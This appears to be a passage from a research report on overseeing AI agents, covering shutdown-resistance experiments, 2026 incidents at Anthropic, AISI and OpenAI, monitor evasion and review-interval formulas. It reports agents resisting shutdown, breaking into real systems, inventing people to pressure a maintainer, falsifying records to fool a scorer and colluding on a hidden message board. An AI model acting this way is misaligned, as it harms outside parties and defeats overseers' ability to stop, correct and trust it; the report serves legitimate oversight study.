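These studies don't directly measure whether an agent and its check share blind spots. A better test would collect harmful actions that agents from several model families proposed unprompted during real work, with the user's limits clearly stated. Each check would judge every action without knowing which agent proposed it. If a check missed 20% of the harmful actions from its own model family but only 10% of those from other families, that would be strong evidence of a shared blind spot. Detecting a difference that large would take about 200 actions in each group, roughly four times as many as Anthropic had in its set of real cases.

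Careful people who know the projects should judge the same actions as the automated checks, with enough time to investigate. If they missed most of what the checks missed, there would be little safety reason to require a person's approval. If they caught many serious cases that every check had allowed, companies would know which kinds of action still need human approval. The test couldn't resolve the objection that a person must understand each act done in their name, because that objection would apply even if the checks made no mistakes.

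## Do models accept correction, and can deception be ruled out?

Approvals, stop commands and logs work better when the agent isn't trying to defeat them. Shutdown experiments and a series of incidents in 2026 give some idea of how often agents work against their overseers, and why.

### The shutdown experiments

The best-known tests of whether models allow themselves to be shut down come from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that began publishing them in 2025. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a later version by Schlatter and colleagues. Thirteen models worked through a list of math problems and had to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would start a script that shut the model down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models,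 OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

In those runs, nobody had told the models to allow the shutdown. When the user's message included an instruction to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. With a clearer instruction to accept the shutdown even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4's rate was still 67%. It fell to 2% only when the message gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

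The placement of the instruction also mattered. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that most models resisted more often when the researchers moved it from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that normally outrank the user's. This is awkward for companies, which would naturally put a rule about stopping in the system prompt.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that unclear instructions explain much of this behavior. The researchers rebuilt the experiment for Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran each version 1,000 times, and used a stricter standard for compliance. The model had to run the command immediately, and even looking through the files first counted as a failure.

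| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| To allow a shutdown if one came | 84% |
| That shutdown had priority over the math, and how to accept it | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had finished the math | 100% |

The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each. In the second version, whenever Gemini didn't comply, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the problems or saving its progress. The threat of replacement made no difference, and the resistance disappeared once the task was over. Google DeepMind concludes that the experiment is better evidence of accidents caused by ambiguous instructions than of a drive to survive, though it doesn't rule out a mild preference for survival.

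One commenter on Google DeepMind's post replied that an instruction can fix only the problem its writer has thought of. On this view, the models did reason, as safety researchers fear, that a shutdown would get in the way of the task, but a clear order outweighed that reasoning. The same reasoning might lead an agent to hide a problem from its overseer, and no order would forbid that unless someone had foreseen it. Thorstad is less worried because the experiment used one task, nothing harmful was at stake, and most of the resistance came from a single model once the instructions were clear.

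The commenter's point is stronger for long tasks, because an engineer can't foresee everything an agent will encounter overnight. But a clear rule about stopping has almost no downside and evidently helps.

### Signed and unsigned requests

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven more recent models on more realistic work. They cut off each recording of a coding agent at ten points, inserted one of six requests to stop and observed what the model did next. They ran 63,000 tests in all, using 100 recordings from two benchmarks and 50 from real developers' sessions. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator.

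The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one benchmark, 3.6% on the other, and 1.4% of tests based on real sessions, where the models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI never failed. Biyani and colleagues also ran the benchmark tests without signatures, and planted fake stop requests in files and query results that the agents read. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, the benchmark with the most failures.

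| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

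When stop requests are unsigned, a model that readily obeys its operator also tends to obey an impostor. Gemini stopped for most of the fake requests, so an attacker could have halted its work by putting a sentence in a data file. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the fake requests but also almost a quarter of the genuine ones. When it could check signatures, it obeyed all the genuine requests. A company can therefore avoid much of the problem by giving its agents a way to verify who is telling them to stop.

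Verification didn't always help. In the real sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model confirmed the request was genuine. Some of these were probably mistakes, because in about a fifth of all failures in those sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the response for postponing. In others, the model prioritized the task or submitting nearly finished work. Kimi treated a warning about its token budget as a reason to hurry, although the message also included an instruction to stop.

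In most failures on the benchmarks, the model issued its next command without comment, so an overseer who looked only for refusals would have missed them. Failures had no consistent relationship with how far the work had got, becoming more common towards the end of the recordings on one benchmark and less common on the other.

An agent may also interfere with attempts to shut down other agents. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which models acted to preserve one another, possibly because they had learned the pattern from human writing. This behavior would matter most where one agent supervises others.

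All these experiments test whether a model cooperates with a message. A harness can end the program without the model's cooperation, but someone still has to notice a reason to do so.

### Four break-ins during tests

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its models had broken into real systems. All four happened during security exercises that required Claude to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. Claude was told there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

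In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. The model downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model concluded it was on a replica of the entire internet, and stopped when it realized its mistake. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

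Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. To test this, its researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the run with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more risk of harm but continued the attack, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been chance, since it usually continued when they reran it.

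Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task, which counts against scheming. The Mythos 5 case is less clear than the others. The model admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers, and weak evidence suggested that its statements were more confident than its internal state.

None of the four human controls worked in time. Nobody had to approve the attacks, nobody knew there was a reason to stop them, and the January incident was discovered only in August, when Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR. Isolation from the internet, which the company had intended, would have prevented all four incidents.

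Anthropic then tested which automated safeguards would have helped. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior, and the check used in auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. Monitors that read the models' reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 attack but caught the other incidents. They missed it because the model's reasoning led them to also classify the environment as simulated. This is good evidence for keeping an agent's explanations away from whatever checks its actions, as auto mode does.

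### The maintainer who refused

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026, but it gave its agents internet access on purpose. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

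In the worst incident, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment.

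This is closer to scheming than anything in Anthropic's four cases, because the agent deceived people and then covered its tracks. However, it deceived outsiders to finish the task AISI had set, and AISI doesn't know how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. In some runs, a faulty prompt led agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. That can't be the whole explanation, since agents also misbehaved when they had the instructions they needed.

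Prior approval worked here because the project accepted no code until a person had agreed to it. Most of Anthropic's 1,053 testers approved a staged dangerous request, but this maintainer knew the project and was judging a stranger's proposal, probably without having just reviewed dozens of routine requests. One refusal can't show how often maintainers would notice such an attack. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

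AISI could also stop the agents once it knew about the problem. Its security team noticed data leaving through an anonymity network, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. But the behavior had begun three days earlier, and AISI had no system for monitoring the evaluation while it ran.

### OpenAI's message board

In the largest incident, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. They had been working in isolated environments on ExploitGym, a very difficult security benchmark. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been unable to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

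The agents were trying to cheat. They already had the answers to their tasks but believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack didn't help them.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes some agents that had doubts about the attack. One recognized that it probably wasn't authorized and waited until another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. An approval rule is useless if an agent accepts approval from anyone. Other agents refused to join, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

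METR also found that agents had researched ways to alter the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. This deliberate concealment fits part of the definition of scheming, but the agents were trying to fool a scorer and pass a test. That difference may matter little to an overseer who relies on the same records.

People missed several chances to stop the agents. An OpenAI team saw activity on an early message board in late May. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious behavior, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the agents overloaded a shared service, and OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board. Evaluations resumed without the team's leaders knowing what the board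 had been for. Agents soon created a new one and broke into Hugging Face on July 11. Another alert came on July 19, and the next day OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in.

The stop worked once OpenAI used it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on July 20 the company temporarily shut down the container service used for training, and computing for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, fell sharply. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the newest models intended for release. The company delayed its largest planned run until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

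OpenAI could shut the agents down without their consent because it controlled the machines they ran on. The shutdown couldn't undo the break-in, and it was expensive. Partly because of the expense, staff may hesitate to stop an evaluation over a single alert, so OpenAI now expects on-call staff to pause the activity after the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

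OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning but wasn't running them on these evaluations. A later test indicated that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The evaluations also lacked ordinary product safeguards. With ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. These figures come from tests designed after the break-in, when OpenAI knew what to look for.

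OpenAI had also paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests hadn't caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring of whole runs.

All three organizations had given agents tasks that were impossible, or seemed to be, with no good way to give up. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a security exercise that could not be solved within its limits. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An engineer who assigns an overnight job can reduce this danger by telling the agent that it may stop and report failure. Developers can also reward models for doing so, as OpenAI says it has begun to do.

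### Means, motive and opportunity

Before these summer incidents, METR had studied whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from mid-February to mid-March. METR considered the agents' means, motive and opportunity, which its *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes.

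METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were considerably worse at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent's actions, all of which a rogue deployment would need to survive for long.

The evidence on motive was mixed. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain lasting power.

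80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes how a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile Claude, to study what opportunities such a model would have. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But models at that time had to write out their reasoning to plan anything so difficult, and Anthropic would have caught the plan almost immediately if it had monitored the researcher's notes the way it could monitor a model's reasoning.

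These findings explain why METR considered a small rogue deployment plausible but not a robust one. For example, agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation. The summer's events broadly fit this conclusion. OpenAI's agents organized without permission on a larger scale than "small" suggests, but the activity ended when the company seriously tried to stop it.

The conclusion is now old, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. If time horizons have kept doubling every 3.6 months, they have grown about fivefold since the study ended. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

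### Tests that models recognize

Developers want to know how a model will behave before they give it real work, but models often recognize when they are being tested. In Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment, Gemini considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of its failures. The figure was 89% for failures that occurred after it had been told to comply.

When a model recognizes that it is being tested, the result can mislead in either direction. A scheming model might behave well because it expects someone to check, while a harmless one might do something it would never do to a real person because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Anthropic ran into the second problem when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But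 the newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

OpenAI's results for its newer model, Astra, are encouraging. In a test based on the ExploitGym incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But OpenAI acknowledges that Astra might recognize when it is being tested, which limits what these results show about its behavior elsewhere.

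More realistic tests should help. The judges in Biyani and colleagues' study found tests built from real developers' sessions significantly harder to recognize than those built from benchmarks. An engineering team could likewise build tests from its own past migrations, but it would have to keep making new ones because published tests can end up in training data.

### The limits of visible reasoning

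Developers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working through a problem. In the summer's incidents, this reasoning was very explicit. One OpenAI agent wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF [Hugging Face] using leaked token", which even a fairly simple monitor could flag.

Developers may not be able to count on such frankness from future models. OpenAI warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor, and Anthropic says improving its monitoring gets harder as models advance. Anthropic also cautions that models don't always write down all their reasoning. The reasoning they write down can also mislead a monitor, as the Mythos 5 attack showed.

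METR's most reassuring finding about opportunity, from early 2026, was that a model had to write out a difficult plan where a monitor could read it. That would no longer hold for a model that could work out such a plan without writing it down. Unwritten reasoning wouldn't by itself be a sign of deception, though, since a skilled engineer also stops writing out the steps of a familiar job, usually for innocent reasons.

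### Two readings of the evidence

On the optimistic reading, models misbehave because they try too hard to finish a task, and nobody has found sustained scheming in ordinary use. The summer's agents worked under unusual conditions, with safeguards switched off and sometimes no legitimate way to succeed, and many described their actions plainly. Clearer instructions, a way to give up and better training should prevent much of this misbehavior, and the newer models' results suggest that some of these measures are already working.

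On a pessimistic reading, people would have trouble finding scheming if it existed. Models recognize tests and don't always write down what they are thinking, and some have falsified records to pass an evaluation. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts after its incidents and found no others as serious, but it was looking for signs of internet access, so the scan could easily have missed a model that quietly weakened a piece of safety research.

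How much an unsuccessful search proves depends on its catch rate. If investigators examine *n* runs, would recognize a share *d* of any scheming in them, and find none, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about

3 / (*n* × *d*).

With no deception found in 30,000 runs, the upper bound on its rate is one run in 9,000 if investigators would recognize 90% of cases, and one in 1,000 if they would recognize 10%. The two sides disagree mainly about *d*, the share of cases investigators would recognize. Researchers can measure this by training a model to pursue a hidden aim, mixing its runs with ordinary ones, and asking investigators who don't know which are which to find them. If investigators still caught most of the planted cases with each new generation of models, finding no deception in real work would be fairly strong evidence for the optimistic reading. If their catch rate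 fell, the same result would be much weaker evidence. A model trained to scheme may be easier to catch than one that learned to do so by itself, so even a high catch rate might overstate how well investigators would do on real cases.

Researchers could also look at what agents do when the task no longer gives them a reason to misbehave. An agent that only wants to finish should stop causing trouble once it has finished or may give up without penalty, while a scheming agent should keep pursuing the same aim across unrelated tasks. Google DeepMind found that models always accepted a shutdown after completing their work, which supports the more optimistic explanation that they only wanted to finish. On the message board, however, some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access for the group, which is less reassuring.

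## How often to check as tasks get longer

If most of an agent's failures are accidents, an overseer can schedule checks much as a factory schedules inspections. The schedule depends on how often the agent goes wrong, how much harm an error does before anyone notices it, and how much of the overseer's time a check takes.

### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple account of how often agents fail. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting minutes by the time a person would need. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

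*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*H*),

where *H* is its time horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The formula also gives the longest task an agent can do at a success rate *p*, which is *H* × log₂(1/*p*). With the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues report for the best public models, an agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of up to about 8.7 hours. For 99% success, the limit is about 23 minutes. Raising the 99% limit to 27 hours would take about six doublings of the horizon, or roughly 22 months if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months.

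Ord suggests that long tasks are chains of steps in which one failed step ruins the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from their mistakes. People may recover better. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord adds that the data combine results from people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern without any recovery from mistakes.

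### Measured reliability falls short of the prediction

METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 don't fit a constant failure rate. In February 2026, METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at about one hour. METR (2026) then corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the 50% estimate to about 12 hours. If the failure rate were constant, a 50% horizon of 12 to 14.5 hours would imply an 80% horizon of roughly four to five hours, rather than about one.

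Earlier models' 80% horizons were also shorter than a constant failure rate would predict, though by less. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found them four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant rate would make them about three times shorter.

Some of the gap may be noise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6. METR had few very long tasks, often had to guess how long they take people, and was running out of tasks the model couldn't do. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as calling the measurement "extremely noisy". But even the low end of that interval, 5.3 hours, would imply an 80% horizon of about 1.7 hours, so noise in this estimate probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

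A better explanation is that some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on 40% of jobs and 45 hours on the other 60%. It would succeed on about half of all 12-hour jobs and 79% of one-hour jobs, even though its failure rate stays constant throughout each job. These success rates almost exactly match METR's result for Opus 4.6.

Repeated runs support this explanation. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's sets of six attempts at the same task. In 83% of the sets, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. So an agent's success depends heavily on the particular task, not only on its length.

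The table shows how much this matters for an agent with a 27-hour horizon. The last column uses METR's S-shaped curve, with success assumed to fall as gradually with task length as METR first estimated for Opus 4.6.

| Required success rate | Longest task with a constant failure rate | Longest task with the Opus 4.6 curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 2 hours |
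| 90% | 4.1 hours | 25 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 16 seconds |

Neither figure in the bottom row was measured. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the estimate. An overseer who needs 99% reliability therefore has to measure how often the agent fails on the kind of work in question.

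### Does the risk change during a run?

If agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, overseers could check often at first and then less often. Zhao quotes a 2026 statement in which Ord withdraws the idea of a constant failure rate and says that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Hamilton reached a similar conclusion by fitting curves to the success rates of leading models.

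Zhao shows that the success curve can't establish this. With the two kinds of job above, the average failure rate falls roughly tenfold over the first five hours because most of the hard jobs have failed by then, even though the agent hasn't become more reliable on the jobs that remain.

Repeated runs can help separate these explanations. If the failure rate stays constant throughout each task, two attempts at a one-hour task are as likely to both succeed as one attempt at an equally difficult two-hour task. Likewise, the task length at which four attempts in a row succeed half the time should be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. Merlet Echavarría found that it was only about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter. In Zhao's statistical model, that means failure becomes more likely as a task goes on, which is the opposite of Ord's revised view.

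But both conclusions assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption on small open models with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each answer feeds into the next calculation. Qwen3-8B got every step of a 24-step task right in 697 of 800 runs, but only in 573 when the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step task. The drop was larger for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, when its task grew from 48 steps to 96.

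In a further experiment on Qwen3-8B, most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and asking for more answers made little difference. Agents on long jobs also accumulate a lot of text, so they might make more errors for a similar reason, though arithmetic in small models is weak evidence about a leading model rewriting software. If they do, dividing a job into shorter tasks could prevent some errors and reveal others sooner.

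There is no good evidence yet that an individual run becomes safer with time. An overseer may still learn from a good start that the job is one of the easier ones. Without that information, a constant rate is a reasonable starting point for deciding how often to check.

### The cheapest review interval

Suppose an overseer checks the agent's work every *T* hours, and each check takes *c* hours of the overseer's time. The checks then cost *c*/*T* for each hour the agent works. Errors occur at a rate of *r* per hour. An error can occur at any point between two checks, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval, *T*/2. If each unnoticed hour costs *w*, the total cost per hour of work is

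*c*/*T* + *rwT*/2.

Longer intervals make the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at

*T* = √(2*c*/(*rw*)).

In 1974, John Young published the same rule for how often a computer should save its state during a long calculation. Saving more often takes more time but reduces the work lost in a crash. Here, a check corresponds to a save, and an agent's error to a crash.

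With a 27-hour horizon and a constant failure rate, *r* is ln 2/27, or about 0.026 errors per hour. If a check takes 15 minutes and each hour of undetected error wastes an hour of someone's time, checking about every 4.4 hours minimizes the total time spent on checks and lost to errors. The table shows how this interval changes when the agent improves or errors waste more time.

| Time horizon | Cost of each hour an error goes unnoticed | Cheapest interval | Checks and errors together, per hour of work |
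|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 1 hour of staff time | 4.4 hours | 7 minutes |
| 108 hours | 1 hour | 8.8 hours | 3 minutes |
| 27 hours | 100 hours | 26 minutes | 68 minutes |

A fourfold increase in the horizon only doubles the best interval between checks. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that interval doubles about every seven months. If an overseer always gives an agent tasks as long as its horizon, a 27-hour task would need about six checks, and a 108-hour task for an agent with four times the horizon would need about twelve. The overseer would therefore check less often but spend more time on each task.

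In the bottom row, an error might be charging customers the wrong amount. Even at the best interval, checks and errors take 68 minutes of staff time for every hour of work the agent does, so having a person do the job might take less staff time. The formula gives the best interval for a job but doesn't show whether the job is worth giving to an agent.

The overseer doesn't need precise figures. Checking at twice or half the rate given by the formula raises the total cost by only 25%. If horizons are off by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered possible, the interval is off by the square root of that, about 1.5, and the total cost rises by about 9%. Getting *w* wrong by a factor of 100 matters much more, because the overseer would check ten times too often or too rarely, and the total cost would be about five times the minimum.

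### When the formula gives the wrong interval

The 4.4 hours are human working time, so an overseer has to convert them into the agent's running time. An agent about five times as fast as a person, as Checkly's perhaps was, does 4.4 hours of work in about 53 minutes. Over an eight-hour night, it would do 40 hours of work and need to be checked nine times.

That conversion fits errors that do more harm as more work is built on them. Other errors do more harm as time passes, such as one that stops customers from logging in. If each hour of elapsed time does harm equal to one hour of staff time, the checking interval that uses the least staff time for the same agent is about two hours. METR (2026) notes that top engineers would be faster than the people it paid to do its tasks, so an engineer who judges jobs by how long they would take a top engineer should assume a somewhat shorter horizon.

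The formula also assumes that every check finds every error. If a reviewer notices only a share *d* of the errors present, and each check gives another independent chance to notice them, the cheapest interval becomes

*T* = √(*c*/(*rw*(1/*d* − ½))).

Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study of AI-written code fixed 39% of the defects. At that rate, the 4.4-hour interval falls to about 2.2 hours. But repeated checks by the same person aren't independent, because someone who misunderstands a piece of code once may misunderstand it every time. More frequent checks may also make people less attentive, as more frequent approvals seem to. A second reviewer or a better test might then help more than another check by the same person.

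Some harm doesn't grow steadily. A mistaken payment does its damage at once, and no review interval can prevent it. Other errors do more harm as later work builds on them. If that harm grows with the square of the time the error goes unnoticed, the best interval between reviews grows with the cube root of the horizon, so a fourfold increase in the horizon lengthens the interval by only about 60%.

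Finally, the formula covers only accidents. A scheming model that knew when the overseer would check could wait to act until just after the check. Checking at random times would remove that advantage, but the model could still do something harmful that takes only a few seconds.

### How many agents one person can supervise

A review interval is useful only if somebody has time to carry out the checks. Researchers who study people supervising several robots estimate the limit with a simple formula:

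number of agents = (time an agent can be left alone ÷ time each check takes) + 1.

The extra one is the agent the person is checking while the others work. If each agent can run for 53 minutes and a check takes 15, then 53/15 + 1 is about 4.5, so one person can supervise four agents. If those agents worked at human speed, each could run for 4.4 hours and the same person could supervise 18. If errors cost 100 times as much, the fast agents would need a check about every five minutes, and the person could supervise only one.

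Even four agents per supervisor is optimistic. Each agent works for 53 minutes and then needs 15 minutes of the supervisor's time, so four agents take up 60 of every 68 minutes. The supervisor has eight minutes left to remember what each agent is doing, deal with an unexpected problem or take a break. If two agents need attention at the same time, one has to wait or keep working unchecked.

Cutting the time per check from 15 minutes to just under 4 raises the limit from four agents to eight, the same gain as quadrupling the horizon. A company may find it easier to speed up checks with clearer logs and better tests than to wait for a model with four times the horizon. This works only if the faster checks don't miss more errors.

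### What happens inside OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers already run more agents than this calculation would allow. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. By October the average was 5.7 per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), an account of a later OpenAI report. For more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once.

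At one 15-minute check for every 53 minutes of running time, 5.7 agent-workdays would require about 13 hours of checking a day. The researchers must be checking less often, more quickly, or both. That may be reasonable, because OpenAI's counts of agents running at once include helpers that other agents start, and a person may check only the combined result. Many mistakes in exploratory research also waste little more than computing time.

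The October data allow a rough test of whether the failure rate is constant. OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed delegated research tasks without anyone stepping in, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to do them. Tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group are about twice as long as those in the two-to-four-hour group, so if the failure rate is constant, the success rate on the longer tasks should be roughly the square of the success rate on the shorter ones.

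| | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Predicted for 4–8 hour tasks | Actual for 4–8 hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 5% | 13% |
| October 2026 | 46% | 21% | 35% |

Agents did better on the longer tasks than a constant rate predicts. Differences in difficulty could explain this, as they could the results for Opus 4.6. Researchers may also delegate a long task only when it seems especially suitable. The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks changed over the year, so better choices about what to delegate may also explain part of the improvement since March.

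For overseers, the low success rate matters more than how slowly it falls as tasks get longer. If tasks in the two groups take about three and six hours on average, the October figures imply a half-life of roughly three to four hours, not 27. With the other assumptions unchanged, the most efficient interval between checks falls from 4.4 hours of work to about an hour and a half. If agents work at five times human speed, one person could then supervise only two of them.

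Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap at 80% success. Naam compares company data with estimates of METR's horizon based on a combined benchmark score. For the same models, those estimates were 33 times as long as the 80% horizon for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Another comparison implies that the 80% horizon was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, which benchmarks with automatic scoring tend to leave out. Some of the delegated tasks may also have been impossible, which would lower the 80% horizon no matter how good the agent was.

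OpenAI's September report also found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. If agents had a 27-hour half-life, and people intervened only to correct errors that would have ruined the task, about 14% of six-hour tasks would have needed help. With a half-life of three to four hours, about 65% to 75% would have needed it. OpenAI's result therefore fits the shorter half-life much better.

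The comparison is loose, because people also intervene to add information or change their minds, and some of those tasks would have succeeded without help. But it shows a problem with using unassisted success to decide how much attention an agent needs. An agent that usually finishes with a little help can be very useful, but someone has to be available to help it.

An average failure rate can also hide large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of their checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). A team that reviewed both kinds of work at the same interval would probably waste time on the checks or miss problems in the coding tasks.

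### Fixed intervals, milestones and pauses

Checking at fixed intervals limits how long an error can go unnoticed, provided the reviewer recognizes it. But a check may come partway through a change. If an engineer reviews a database migration when only half the files use the new database, many tests will fail just because the migration is unfinished. The engineer then has to work out which failures matter, which makes the check slower and less reliable.

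Checks at milestones are usually easier. In a migration, these might come when the agent finishes its plan, when the first component passes its tests, and just before the agent changes the live database. Each gives the engineer something complete to judge, and the last gives a chance to catch mistakes before they affect live data. But milestones can be far apart, and an agent that gets stuck may never reach the next one. The agent that spent 81 turns claiming to wait for a reply would have gone unreviewed for as long as its overseer waited for it to finish. A milestone schedule therefore also needs a time limit, after which someone checks even if the agent hasn't reached the next milestone.

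An agent can also choose when to pause, as Claude Code does when it asks for clarification. If asking prevents half of the agent's errors, the best interval between checks grows by about 40%, from 4.4 hours to 6.2. Preventing three quarters would double it. Unnecessary questions reduce the benefit because each takes up the overseer's time. The overseer still needs scheduled checks for errors that the agent doesn't notice or tries to hide.

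Automatic tests can lengthen the interval between checks further. Suppose waking an engineer is as bad as losing two hours of work. For the agent that does 40 hours' worth of work in a night, the schedule with the smallest total loss would still wake the engineer about every two and a half hours. Leaving the agent alone until morning would minimize the loss only if tests caught about 90% of its errors during the night and the agent corrected them. This is much more plausible for a migration than for open-ended research.

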